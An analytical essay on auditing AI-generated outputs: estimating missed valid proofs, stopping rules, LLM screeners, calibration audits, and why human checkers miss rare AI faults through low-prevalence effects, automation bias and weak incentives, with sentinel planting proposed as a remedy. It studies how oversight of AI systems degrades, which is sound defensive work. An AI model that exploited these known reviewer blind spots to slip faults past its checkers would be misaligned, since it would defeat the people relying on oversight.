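Using checks for training can help a lot if much screening lies ahead. Raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the number of valid proofs found in 100 monthly checks from 12 to 27. Suppose the institution could achieve this by using 50 of one month's checks for training. It would lose fewer than six valid proofs that month, because it would skip the lower-ranked half of the candidates it would otherwise have checked, and it would gain about 15 in every later month. In the last month of a project, the same training would bring no gain. A new version of the generator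 could also make the labels out of date before the gains made up for the lost proofs.

A screen is unlikely to learn that much from 50 checks, though. If mathematicians choose 50 proofs at random, an average of 0.5 will be valid, so the screen would learn almost entirely from invalid proofs. Active learning usually selects the records that the screen is least sure about, which gives a better mixture. The screen is least sure at q = 0.5, but with the stakes used here, checks are most valuable at q = 0.2. The screen also learns more from a reviewer who records where a proof fails than from one who records only a verdict. Nie and colleagues' validator, for instance, learned from labelled errors.

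A more serious problem arises when a screen learns only from the proofs it ranked highest. If it gives low scores to valid proofs that use an unfamiliar method, nobody checks them, and no label corrects the mistake. Transpara's developers could partly avoid this because missed cancers tend to be discovered later. According to Lång and colleagues, the training data contained more than 10,000 cancers with labels based on biopsies. The data included areas on earlier mammograms where a cancer had been visible but radiologists hadn't detected it. Valid proofs that nobody reads aren't discovered this way, so an institution has to check some of the proofs its screen rejected to get the same kind of correction.

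## Estimating what the screen missed and when to stop

Checking rejected proofs can correct a screen, and it also shows how many valid proofs the screen has missed. In the running example, mathematicians check the 100 highest-scoring proofs and find 27 valid ones, a hit rate of 27%. They can't tell from this hit rate whether the other 9,900 proofs, which the institution rejects by default, contain three more valid ones or 3,000. A screen that recognises only short valid proofs could have a high hit rate and still reject every long valid proof.

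*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checks on the kept records alone can't rule out that every rejected record is valid. Suppose a method uses only those checks and guarantees, for any pool, an upper limit on the number of valid proofs missed. A second pool could have the same 100 checked proofs, but with all 9,900 rejected proofs valid. The method receives the same evidence from both pools, so it must give the same limit for both, and that limit must be at least 9,900 to hold in the second pool. Nobody would believe that every rejected proof is valid, but that judgment relies on knowledge from outside the checks.

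### What a clean sample can rule out

Some checks therefore have to go to randomly chosen rejected proofs. If a fraction r of the rejected proofs is valid, the chance that n random checks find none of the valid ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 1%, it takes 299 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If n checks find none, the largest r that would give this result at least 5% of the time is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

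Suppose the mathematicians check 300 of the 9,900 rejected proofs at random and find no valid ones. Up to 1% of the rejected proofs, or 99, could still be valid, so recall could be as low as 27 ÷ (27 + 99), or 21%. In the example, 73 valid proofs remain, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 11% of the time. On average the sample would contain two, which isn't much more informative, because that result is compatible with anywhere from 8 to about 240 missed proofs, or a recall of 77% to 10% (own arithmetic).

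Stronger claims quickly require an impractical number of checks. To rule out a recall below 50%, the mathematicians would need about 1,000 random checks that find no valid proofs. Ruling out a recall below 90% would take about 5,200, more than half of the rejected pool (own arithmetic). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no audit that has to work for every possible screen can do much better. If none of N₀ rejected records is a missed case, an audit that can usually rule out m missed cases must check on the order of N₀ ÷ m records. If m valid proofs lie at random places in the pool, T checks have at most a Tm ÷ N₀ chance of finding any. When T is much smaller than N₀ ÷ m, the auditor will therefore nearly always see the same results as in a pool with no valid proofs.

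An institution with 100 checks a month could set aside ten of them for randomly chosen rejected proofs. It would lose about 1.5 of its 27 monthly finds, because it would skip the ten lowest-ranked proofs it would otherwise have checked. It would need two and a half years to collect 300 random checks (own arithmetic). By then, the generator and the screen will probably both have changed, and the early checks will be weak evidence about the new versions.

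Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow engineers to improve the screen using valid proofs found in the audit, but the same checks can't certify the improved screen, which needs a new random sample. Their limits also assume that checkers recognise every valid proof they draw. An institution can test this by planting proofs known to be valid.

### Sampling some records more heavily

The institution can sample rejected proofs at different rates, as long as it knows the rates. In a method that the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, each valid proof found in the sample counts as 1 ÷ π valid proofs, where π is the chance it had of being selected. A valid proof that had a 10% chance of selection therefore counts as ten.

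In the running example with normal scores, about 44 of the 73 missed proofs are among the 1,000 ranked just below the cut-off, and the other 29 are among the remaining 8,900. Suppose the mathematicians check 100 from the first group and 200 from the second. Each valid proof they find counts as 10 if it is in the first group and 44.5 if it is in the second. If they find four in the first group and one in the second, they estimate that the screen missed 84.5 valid proofs.

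Over many repetitions, these estimates would average to the true 73, with a standard deviation of about 40. A uniform sample of 300 has a standard deviation of about 48. If the sampling rate instead varied smoothly, in proportion to the square root of each proof's probability of being valid, the standard deviation would fall to about 35. A uniform sample would need about 560 checks to match that (own arithmetic). Poor scores would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, unless the institution gave some records no chance of selection.

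Weighting is less useful for showing that little is missing. If the 200 checks of the lower group find no valid proofs, that group could still contain about 134, whereas if 300 uniform checks find none, the whole pool could contain 99 (own arithmetic). An institution should therefore concentrate on the plausible rejects if it trusts its scores and wants a good estimate, and sample more evenly if it fears a blind spot.

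When people haven't checked everything that passed the screen, estimating recall means estimating the number of valid items among those that passed as well as among those rejected. In that case, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari draw a separate sample from each group, and combine a lower limit on the number of valid items kept with an upper limit on the number rejected. The milder pass-or-reject screen passes 1,080 proofs, including 90 of the 100 valid ones. If checks of 100 randomly chosen passed proofs find eight valid ones and checks of 300 rejected proofs find none, the institution can say with 95% confidence only that the screen keeps at least 26% of valid proofs (own arithmetic), although it actually keeps 90%.

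### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers face the same problem in legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gives the other relevant documents. According to *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026), stopping rules that aim for a set recall began in this setting, where a party may have to show statistically that it has found enough. Software ranks or filters the documents, and people review those it selects. The reviewers can estimate what they missed by checking a random sample of the discarded documents, which is called an *elusion* test.

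Suppose a firm discards 900,000 documents, and a random sample of 1,500 of them contains nothing relevant. By the rule of three, up to 0.2% of the discarded documents, or 1,800, could still be relevant. If the firm has already found 8,000 relevant documents, its recall is at least 82%. If it has found only 800, its recall could be as low as 31% (own arithmetic). A low rate of relevant documents among the discards therefore does not by itself establish high recall. A court also needs to know how many documents the firm discarded and how many relevant ones it found.

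### Ranked screening in literature reviews

A *systematic review* gathers all the studies on a question, usually a medical one, and combines their results. The reviewers search databases broadly and read thousands of titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant. Finished reviews are useful for testing stopping rules because researchers know which records the reviewers kept and can replay the screening under a different rule.

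In ranked screening, reviewers first label a small batch of records as relevant or irrelevant. A model learns from these labels and ranks the unread records. The reviewers then read and label the highest-ranked batch, and the model learns from the new labels. If the model ranks well, most of the relevant records appear early, and the reviewers can stop before reading everything. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, compared several rules for when to stop.

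Under one older rule, reviewers estimate the number of relevant records from a random sample at the start, and stop when they have found that many or a set share of them. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of five relevant records in a sample of 100, which suggests 500 in a pool of 10,000. But that sample is compatible with anything from about 160 to 1,130 (own arithmetic). Reviewers will stop too early if the estimate is too low, and will read the whole pool looking for studies that don't exist if it is far too high. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated that, with 500 relevant records in 20,000 and a starting sample of 1,000, the rule would both reach 95% recall and save some work only 23% of the time.

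Another common rule is for reviewers to stop after a fixed run of irrelevant records, such as 50 in a row. The length of the run doesn't correspond to a particular level of recall, because the same run can occur with many or few relevant records left unread.

### A statistical test for stopping

Under Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's own rule, reviewers switch at some point from reading records in ranked order to drawing unread ones at random. After each draw, they calculate how likely they would have been to find so few relevant records if recall were still below the target. They stop screening when this probability drops below 5%.

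If ranked reading found R relevant records, random sampling has found k more and the target recall is τ, then a recall below the target means that the number of relevant records left when sampling began was at least

K = (R + k) ÷ τ − R + 1, rounded down.

The probability of finding k or fewer of these K in the sample comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

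One of their test sets had 5,999 records, of which 47 were relevant. The model had found 45 of these, more than 95%, after people had read 970 records. With R = 45 and k = 0, K is 3, so the reviewers would have to rule out three relevant records among the remaining 5,029. This would take about 3,180 random draws without a find, and more if they found one. In another set, the reviewers had to rule out 13 relevant records among 3,369, which would take only about 690 draws without a find (own arithmetic). The test therefore requires the most checking when targets are rarest, as they are among AI-written proofs.

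Callaghan and Müller-Hansen replayed the screening 100 times on each of 21 data sets, with a target of 95% recall at 95% confidence. They also tested a variant that skips random sampling and treats the documents most recently read in ranked order as if they were a random sample.

| Stopping rule | Work saved | Runs that missed the recall target |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from a starting sample | Most often none | 39.67% |
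| 50 irrelevant records in a row | 41% on average | 39% |
| Statistical test with random sampling | 15% on average | 3.29% |
| Statistical test on ranked records | 17% on average | 0.95% |

The variant did better on both counts, but it guards against stopping too early only if the model ranks well enough that the records people have just read are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones. A model that ranks an unfamiliar type of relevant study at the bottom would break this assumption, and the replayed reviews may not have included such a case. Random sampling doesn't depend on the ranking, so a poor model only reduces the work saved. Both versions repeat the test after every record without formally correcting for the repetition, which in theory gives them extra chances to stop too early. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge this but argue that, given the results, it matters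 little in practice.

Many published reviews don't state a stopping rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that had excluded some records automatically and found that 57 gave no stopping criterion. Only seven discussed the biases or limitations of doing so. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) called for better practice in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*.

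### Language models as screeners

A language model can judge every abstract against written criteria without learning from people's labels. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a recall of 90% to 100% and reduced the workload by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 reduced it by 76% to 99%, but its recall was only 77% to 89%. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025), a model kept every study that ended up in a regularly updated review, and its developers estimated that it would save about 80% of the work on each update.

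These results are promising, but the reviews contained few relevant studies. The five reviews in the first test had between 20 and 70 each. A model that finds all 20 could still have a true recall as low as 86%, and one that finds all 70 could have a true recall as low as about 96% (own arithmetic). Researchers in both projects also refined their prompts in several rounds. If they measured recall on studies that had influenced the wording, the figures would be too high, for the same reason that an audit used to design a screen can't also be used to certify it.

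The human decisions used as the correct answers can also be wrong. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* warns that tired or overinclusive screeners probably introduced errors. If human screeners missed a study that the model would have kept, the comparison would wrongly count it against the model, and a study that both missed would go unnoticed.

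Newer models may well do better. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* points out that most published tests used models that were already out of date, and the same is now true of Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But a better model's recall on a new review isn't much easier to prove. Suppose a model screens 4,000 records, rejects 3,800 and passes 200, and people find 20 relevant studies among the 200. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the reviewers would have to read about 2,950 of the rejected records without finding another relevant study (own arithmetic). That would cancel out most of the work saved. For small reviews, the evidence for trusting the model has to come largely from its record on many similar reviews.

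### When missed studies change the conclusion

A review can miss many studies and still reach the right conclusion, since a few large studies often dominate the evidence. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, therefore tested a rule that stops screening when the answer looks settled. They used 135 questions from reviews of diagnostic tests, such as whether a blood test detects more than 75% of infections. After each relevant study, the rule updates the test's estimated accuracy and the 95% confidence interval around it. Screening stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

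| Question about the diagnostic test | Same answer as with all the evidence | Relevant studies found | Records left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it detect more than 75% of cases? | 92.6% | 41.5% | 74.1% |
| Does it give false alarms in fewer than 10% of healthy people? | 97.0% | 30.9% | 85.3% |

The rule therefore gave a different answer on ten of the 135 questions about detection and four of those about false alarms (own arithmetic). A more conventional rule that aimed for 70% recall gave the same answer as the full evidence every time, but it found 98% of the relevant studies and left only about 60% of the records unread. The comparison treats the answer from all the available studies as correct, so it can't reveal errors that come from the studies themselves. It also didn't use language models as screeners. If a model systematically misses small trials or trials with disappointing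 results, the missing studies could shift the conclusion much more than the same number of studies left unread at the bottom of a ranking.

A review often has several purposes, and a stable answer to the main question may not be enough for the others. Reviewers might establish whether a drug works long before they find the few studies that report a rare side effect. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* recommends that reviewers set an acceptable error for each purpose in advance, and stop screening only when they have met every one of these limits.

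Fletcher and Stevenson's decision-theoretic study uses a rule that continues the search only while the next document is worth more than the cost of reading it. In their simulated patent search, one earlier publication of the invention was enough to settle the decision. When both kinds of error were equally costly, the simplest version of the rule required reading about six documents per application and led to the right decision 92% of the time. A rule that certified recall required reading 2,148 and always led to the right decision. Each additional correct decision therefore took about 26,000 more documents. That is far too much reading for most patents but could be worthwhile for one worth billions.

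Someone searching for a single counterexample to a conjecture can similarly stop at the first one that passes a check. The institution with 10,000 proofs can't stop at its first valid proof, because each valid proof may be a separate result, and finding 27 of them doesn't make the 73 it misses less valuable.

### Whether rarer errors are harder to audit

Better AI models are easier to approve if the acceptable error rate stays the same. By the rule of three, it takes 300 checks without an error to show that an error rate is below 1%. A model with a true error rate of 0.8% passes all 300 only 9% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time (own arithmetic). Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, extends the difficulty of finding rare cases to a much broader claim, that better models are harder to audit because they make fewer errors. This is partly true, since showing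 that an error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean checks, but that is a stricter standard than 1%.

Wang's main theorem concerns *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two. To estimate it, an auditor groups answers by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its confidence. Wide groups hide differences within them, while narrow ones contain too few answers for a good estimate. Wang proves that, in the worst case, even the best method has an error of the order of

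(L × ε ÷ m)^(1/3),

where ε is the model's error rate, m is the number of answers with known correctness, and L limits how quickly the gap can change with confidence. The proof leaves a logarithmic factor unresolved. Because of the cube root, halving the error of the estimate takes eight times as many labelled answers.

Under this formula, the calibration estimate gets more precise in absolute terms as the model's errors become rarer, but less precise relative to the error rate. With L at 1 and 10,000 labelled answers, the formula gives 0.025 when the error rate is 16%, about a sixth of that rate, and 0.010 when the error rate is 1%, which is as large as the rate itself. To keep the ratio constant, the auditor needs a hundred times as many labels whenever the error rate falls tenfold (own arithmetic). Wang assumes that the uncertainty should shrink in proportion to the error rate. This makes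 sense for comparing two excellent models, but less so for deciding whether one model is good enough to use.

Wang also claims that most published safety improvements are too small to verify. The supporting table compares the limit for calibration with typical gains on benchmarks such as HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified, which measure the share of tasks solved. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the calibration limit is nearly five times the accuracy limit. When Wang compared accuracy scores with the accuracy limit instead, 77% of 64 differences between models were large enough to verify.

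Another of Wang's main claims is that a model's evaluation of itself, or one model's evaluation of another, provides "exactly zero information" about calibration without correct answers. The proof compares two worlds in which the models produce identical outputs but different answers are correct, much like Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's two pools. It shows that no method can guarantee a good estimate from outputs alone, but outputs may still be informative in practice, where an auditor may already have tested a judging model on similar questions with known answers. Wang's experiments add little support. They mostly found no significant correlation between confidence and the size of the calibration gap, but several of the reported values match correlations across only three to five groups of answers (own arithmetic), too few to make a significant result likely.

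Wang's argument that the work of verification grows exponentially with the number of steps in an AI system has a logical gap. Wang shows that L for the whole system is *at most* roughly the product of the values for each step, then treats that product as a minimum. A ten-step system could have a small L, and auditing it would then take far less work than the formula implies. An auditor who only wants the error rate of the final output can also ignore the steps and check a random sample of outputs. The rule of three applies to that sample regardless of how many steps the system has.

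More practically, Wang shows that auditors can do much better by choosing which confidence levels to sample. The lowest achievable error is then proportional to √(ε ÷ m) and no longer depends on L. In Wang's illustration of an audit under the European Union's AI Act, with ten demographic groups, random sampling would need 1.25 million labelled medical images, more than the roughly 707,000 available. Ignoring constant factors, the formula for chosen samples gives about 25,000 for the same audit (own arithmetic).

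## Keeping human checkers accurate when target cases are rare

In the running example, finding no valid proofs in 300 random checks rules out more than about 99 missed valid proofs only if the mathematicians recognise every valid proof they read. If they recognise only half, the same result is consistent with nearly 200 missed proofs (own arithmetic). Even skilled people can be bad at recognising rare things, because rarity changes how much evidence they want before they say "yes".

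### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a reviewer might reach a wrong verdict. The reviewer may be unable to tell faulty code from sound code, or may tell them apart quite well but demand too much evidence before reporting a fault.

Suppose a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each code change. For sound changes, suspicion is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty changes, the distribution is the same except that it has a higher mean, d′. This d′ is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, the same shift that determined a screen's AUC. The *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer reports a fault. Lowering it catches more faults and raises more false alarms, but doesn't change d′.

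Both can be worked out from test results:

d′ = z(share of faults detected) − z(share of sound records reported as faulty),

where z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the curve below it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the AI's ratings and objected to 10% of its correct ones. Their d′ was therefore −0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.13. With the same sensitivity and a lower criterion, they could have caught 73% of the errors by objecting to 30% of the correct ratings (own arithmetic).

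The criterion that minimizes mistakes depends on prevalence (p) and equals d′ ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′. The table applies this formula to a fairly good reviewer, with a d′ of 2 (own arithmetic).

| Share of records with a fault | Best criterion | Faults missed | Sound records reported as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 99% | Almost none |

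With 100 faults in 10,000 code changes, a reviewer using a criterion of 1 misses 16 faults and raises about 1,570 false alarms, while one using a criterion of 3.3 misses 90 and raises five. The second reviewer makes far fewer errors overall but is nearly useless as a safeguard. If a missed fault does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence goes back to 1. So a reviewer who becomes more reluctant to flag changes as faults get rarer may be minimizing the number of errors when the institution wants to minimize harm.

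### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people become more likely to miss a target as it gets rarer. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. The table lists the study's miss rates, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, alongside two later comparisons.

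| Searchers | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory volunteers | 7% (half of the images had a target) | 30% (1% had one) |
| Expert mammographers | 12% (session with many cancers) | 30% (ordinary clinical work) |
| Players of a search game | 8% (items that appeared more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time) |

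*Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammographers read the same cancers in a special session and during their normal working day. The two settings differ in more than prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap between them. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

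The third row comes from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. Players had 78 illegal items to look for, 30 of them extremely rare, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players seemed to adjust to the frequency of each item separately. A reviewer who sees faults every day may therefore still overlook a kind of fault that turns up once a year.

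In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between conditions where 40–60% of trials had a target and conditions where 1–30% did. When targets were rare, the criterion, meaning how much evidence people required before reporting a target, rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Professional radiologists and security officers shifted their criterion about as much as novices did. The true average shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the biggest shifts and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

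Telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift toward saying "no" larger. When targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that a "no" was correct, so people learn to keep saying it. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift in the opposite direction and start to count borderline cases as targets. Most reviewers get slow feedback on each record or none at all, so laboratory experiments that provide it after every trial may overstate the problem.

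Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that they stop paying attention to the task. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a warning to be less strict might help people who require too much evidence before reporting a target, but it won't help people who never looked at the right part of the image.

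Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies in which people look at pictures for a few seconds. A mathematician who spends three days on a proof has much more time to recover from a lapse. Expectations probably still influence such a reader, but the laboratory miss rates may not carry over.

### Why screening helps and better AI can hurt

In discovery, a screen raises prevalence among the records that people check, from 1% to 27% in the running example with an AUC of 0.90. A reader with a d′ of 2 who wants to minimise mistakes would miss 90% of the valid proofs at a prevalence of 1%, and 31% at a prevalence of 27% (own arithmetic). The screen therefore gives readers more valid proofs and also makes them more willing to accept those proofs. However, the invalid proofs that pass a good screen tend to look convincing, which may lower readers' sensitivity.

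In inspection, the targets are faults in the AI system's work, so every improvement in the system makes them rarer. Checkers then miss a larger share of the faults, but fewer usually escape overall. If prevalence fell from 50% to 1% and miss rates rose from 7% to 30%, as in the laboratory, the share of records with an undetected fault would fall from 3.5% to 0.3%, a twelvefold improvement compared with fiftyfold for the AI alone (own arithmetic). If volume also grows, as at the review agency whose applications tripled, the number of undetected faults falls by less. An institution that expects human review to remove a constant share of faults will overestimate its safety more with each new model.

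Institutions can partly raise the share of target cases that reviewers see by using an initial screen to send them only the most suspicious records. This doesn't help with a kind of fault that both the screen and the reviewers rarely encounter.

### Deference to a machine's verdict

Reviewers who can see an AI system's verdict may also make mistakes because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

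Human checkers can be much less accurate when an AI suggestion is wrong than when it is right. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but still left a large drop.

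*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether the physicians failed to see the errors or accepted the drafts too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

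*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with 1,592 members of the public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, but that percentage appears to count every trial, including those with correct advice, so the rate among people who received bad advice must have been higher. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) likewise found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment, and that they put in less effort when the AI was confident.

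These results are compatible. A reviewer can stop looking when an AI gives a confident answer, but stubbornly overrule it after forming their own view. Training reviewers to defer less could do harm in the second situation. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer follows 50% of its wrong verdicts and 95% of its right ones. The reviewer is then wrong on 7.3% of records. If training reduces those shares to 30% and 90%, the reviewer is wrong on 11% (own arithmetic). The training could still be worthwhile as a safeguard against rare, serious faults, because accepting a wrong verdict and rejecting a right one do different amounts of harm.

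### Time for each record

Reviewers with too much to read can lower their standards without saying so. In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang describe organisations where a report's writer once did about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%. With generative AI, the writer does less than 20%, because a plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to correct. Reviewers told Tate and Yang that they sometimes "let it go". Their account comes from an industry panel and includes no error rates, but it agrees with Naito's evidence that patent examiners with less time grant weaker patents.

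How time pressure affects deference to AI is less clear. *What's the Difference?* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. AI advice that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate reinforced the mistake, but less so under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, concludes that earlier results on time pressure conflict and probably depend on the task. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and the criterion shift.

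*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how detection grows with effort, using an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than a human as the reviewer. The model checked financial briefs against company statements and could look up a limited number of lines. It caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. If human checking follows a similar pattern, a team with nine look-ups would catch about 2.9 errors by using one on each of nine faulty briefs, but only one error by using all nine on a single brief (own arithmetic). Spreading look-ups across briefs finds more errors for the same effort, but it can't confirm that any particular brief is correct.

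The same study shows how better AI can make thorough checking look wasteful. In it, each look-up takes three minutes and each missed error loses ten hours. Checking every line of a brief takes nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes).

### Paying people to stay alert

Even when a check is well worth its cost, a firm may be unable to get its reviewers to do it. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. They argue that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general proof.

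The firm can't see how carefully a reviewer checks, so it pays for correct results. Suppose that a careful check takes $2 worth of effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors, and that the reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final record is correct. If the AI's error rate in this example is p, a reviewer who passes everything earns the bonus with probability 1 − p. Checking raises that probability by only 0.8p, so the bonus must be at least $2 ÷ (0.8p) to make checking worthwhile. The last column assumes that an escaped error costs the firm $10,000 (own arithmetic).

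| AI error rate | Smallest sufficient bonus per record | Value of the check to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | $800 |
| 1% | $250 | $80 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | $8 |

At an error rate of 1%, $2 of effort would save the firm $80, but the firm would have to pay $250 to get that effort, so it probably won't. Bastani and Cachon argue that managers in this position may delay adopting good AI tools, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

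Yin and colleagues prove that if reviewers are neutral about risk and their pay depends linearly on the number of correct results, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1 ÷ p. For more elaborate schemes, the minimum they prove grows only with the logarithm of 1 ÷ p. From the first row of the table to the last, the linear minimum grows 100-fold and the logarithmic part of the minimum for elaborate schemes triples, so such schemes may avoid much of the problem. The proof also assumes that pay can't be negative. If the firm could fine a reviewer $250 for each wrong record at an error rate of 1%, a careful reviewer would lose an average of 50 cents per record and still have full incentive to check (own arithmetic). The threat of losing a good job works a little like such a fine, which may be why salaried professionals don't all stop checking.

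Some evidence supports the prediction that people put in less effort when the AI is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters given better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those given worse AI. The experiment didn't vary pay, so it supports the claim about effort more strongly than the claim about how much money would restore it.

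Financial rewards may not fully solve the problem either. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for some targets improved detection of the rare ones, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. A reviewer who wants to find faults can still drift towards requiring more evidence before reporting one.

### Planting known cases

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers in a way that doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. The firm forces the AI to give a wrong answer on a small random share of records, called *sentinels*, and pays a bonus for each one that the reviewer corrects. If 2% of records are sentinels and the bonus is $125, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors earns an average of $2 per record (0.02 × 0.8 × $125), which just covers the effort of checking. The average is the same whether the AI errs once in 100 records or once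 in a million (own arithmetic). Ordinary spot checks provide little incentive when the AI is nearly always right, because a lazy reviewer still passes nearly all of them.

The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors, since they can then check only those records and approve the rest without checking. Planted errors may also be cruder than an AI system's real mistakes, which are often subtle. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of planted errors that were off by four points on the rating scale but only 29% of those that were off by two. Somebody must also make sure that no planted error goes into use.

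Planting faulty records also raises prevalence, and at first this takes little work. If one record in 100 is faulty, an institution needs to add ten faulty records to reach 10% prevalence. To reach 50%, it would need to add 98, nearly doubling the reading (own arithmetic).

It is doubtful that a few planted cases make people better at finding real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, such as forcing people to respond more slowly and adding common targets alongside the rare ones. The only remedy that improved detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and giving feedback only during those bursts. It also raised false alarms, as expected if it lowered people's criterion for reporting a target but left their sensitivity unchanged. According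 to its title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials "does not improve sensitivity over double screening".

Misleading feedback can shift the criterion further. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people so willing to say "yes" that the usual pattern reversed. Professionals would presumably soon discover such a deception and stop trusting their feedback. It seems safer to give honest feedback during practice sessions with many faults, and little feedback during routine work.

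### A second reader

A second reader helps most when the first reader's misses are random. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that people reliably miss 5–10% of clearly visible targets in a simple search, and that someone who misses a target once is usually no more likely to miss it again. If all misses were random, two readers who each miss 30% would both miss only 9%. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found that for one type of display, people missed the target on both viewings 17.8% of the time, much more often than chance would predict. If half of the cases in a reader's 30% are ones that everybody misses, adding a second reader reduces the total missed only to about 18% (own arithmetic).

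The way an institution combines the verdicts matters as much. Suppose two independent readers each have a d′ of 2, and the total false-alarm rate is limited to 5%. One reader alone catches 64% of faults. If either reader's objection is enough, and both set stricter thresholds to stay within the 5%, they catch 77%. If they combine their levels of suspicion before deciding, they catch 88% (own arithmetic), because this keeps information that a yes-or-no verdict discards.

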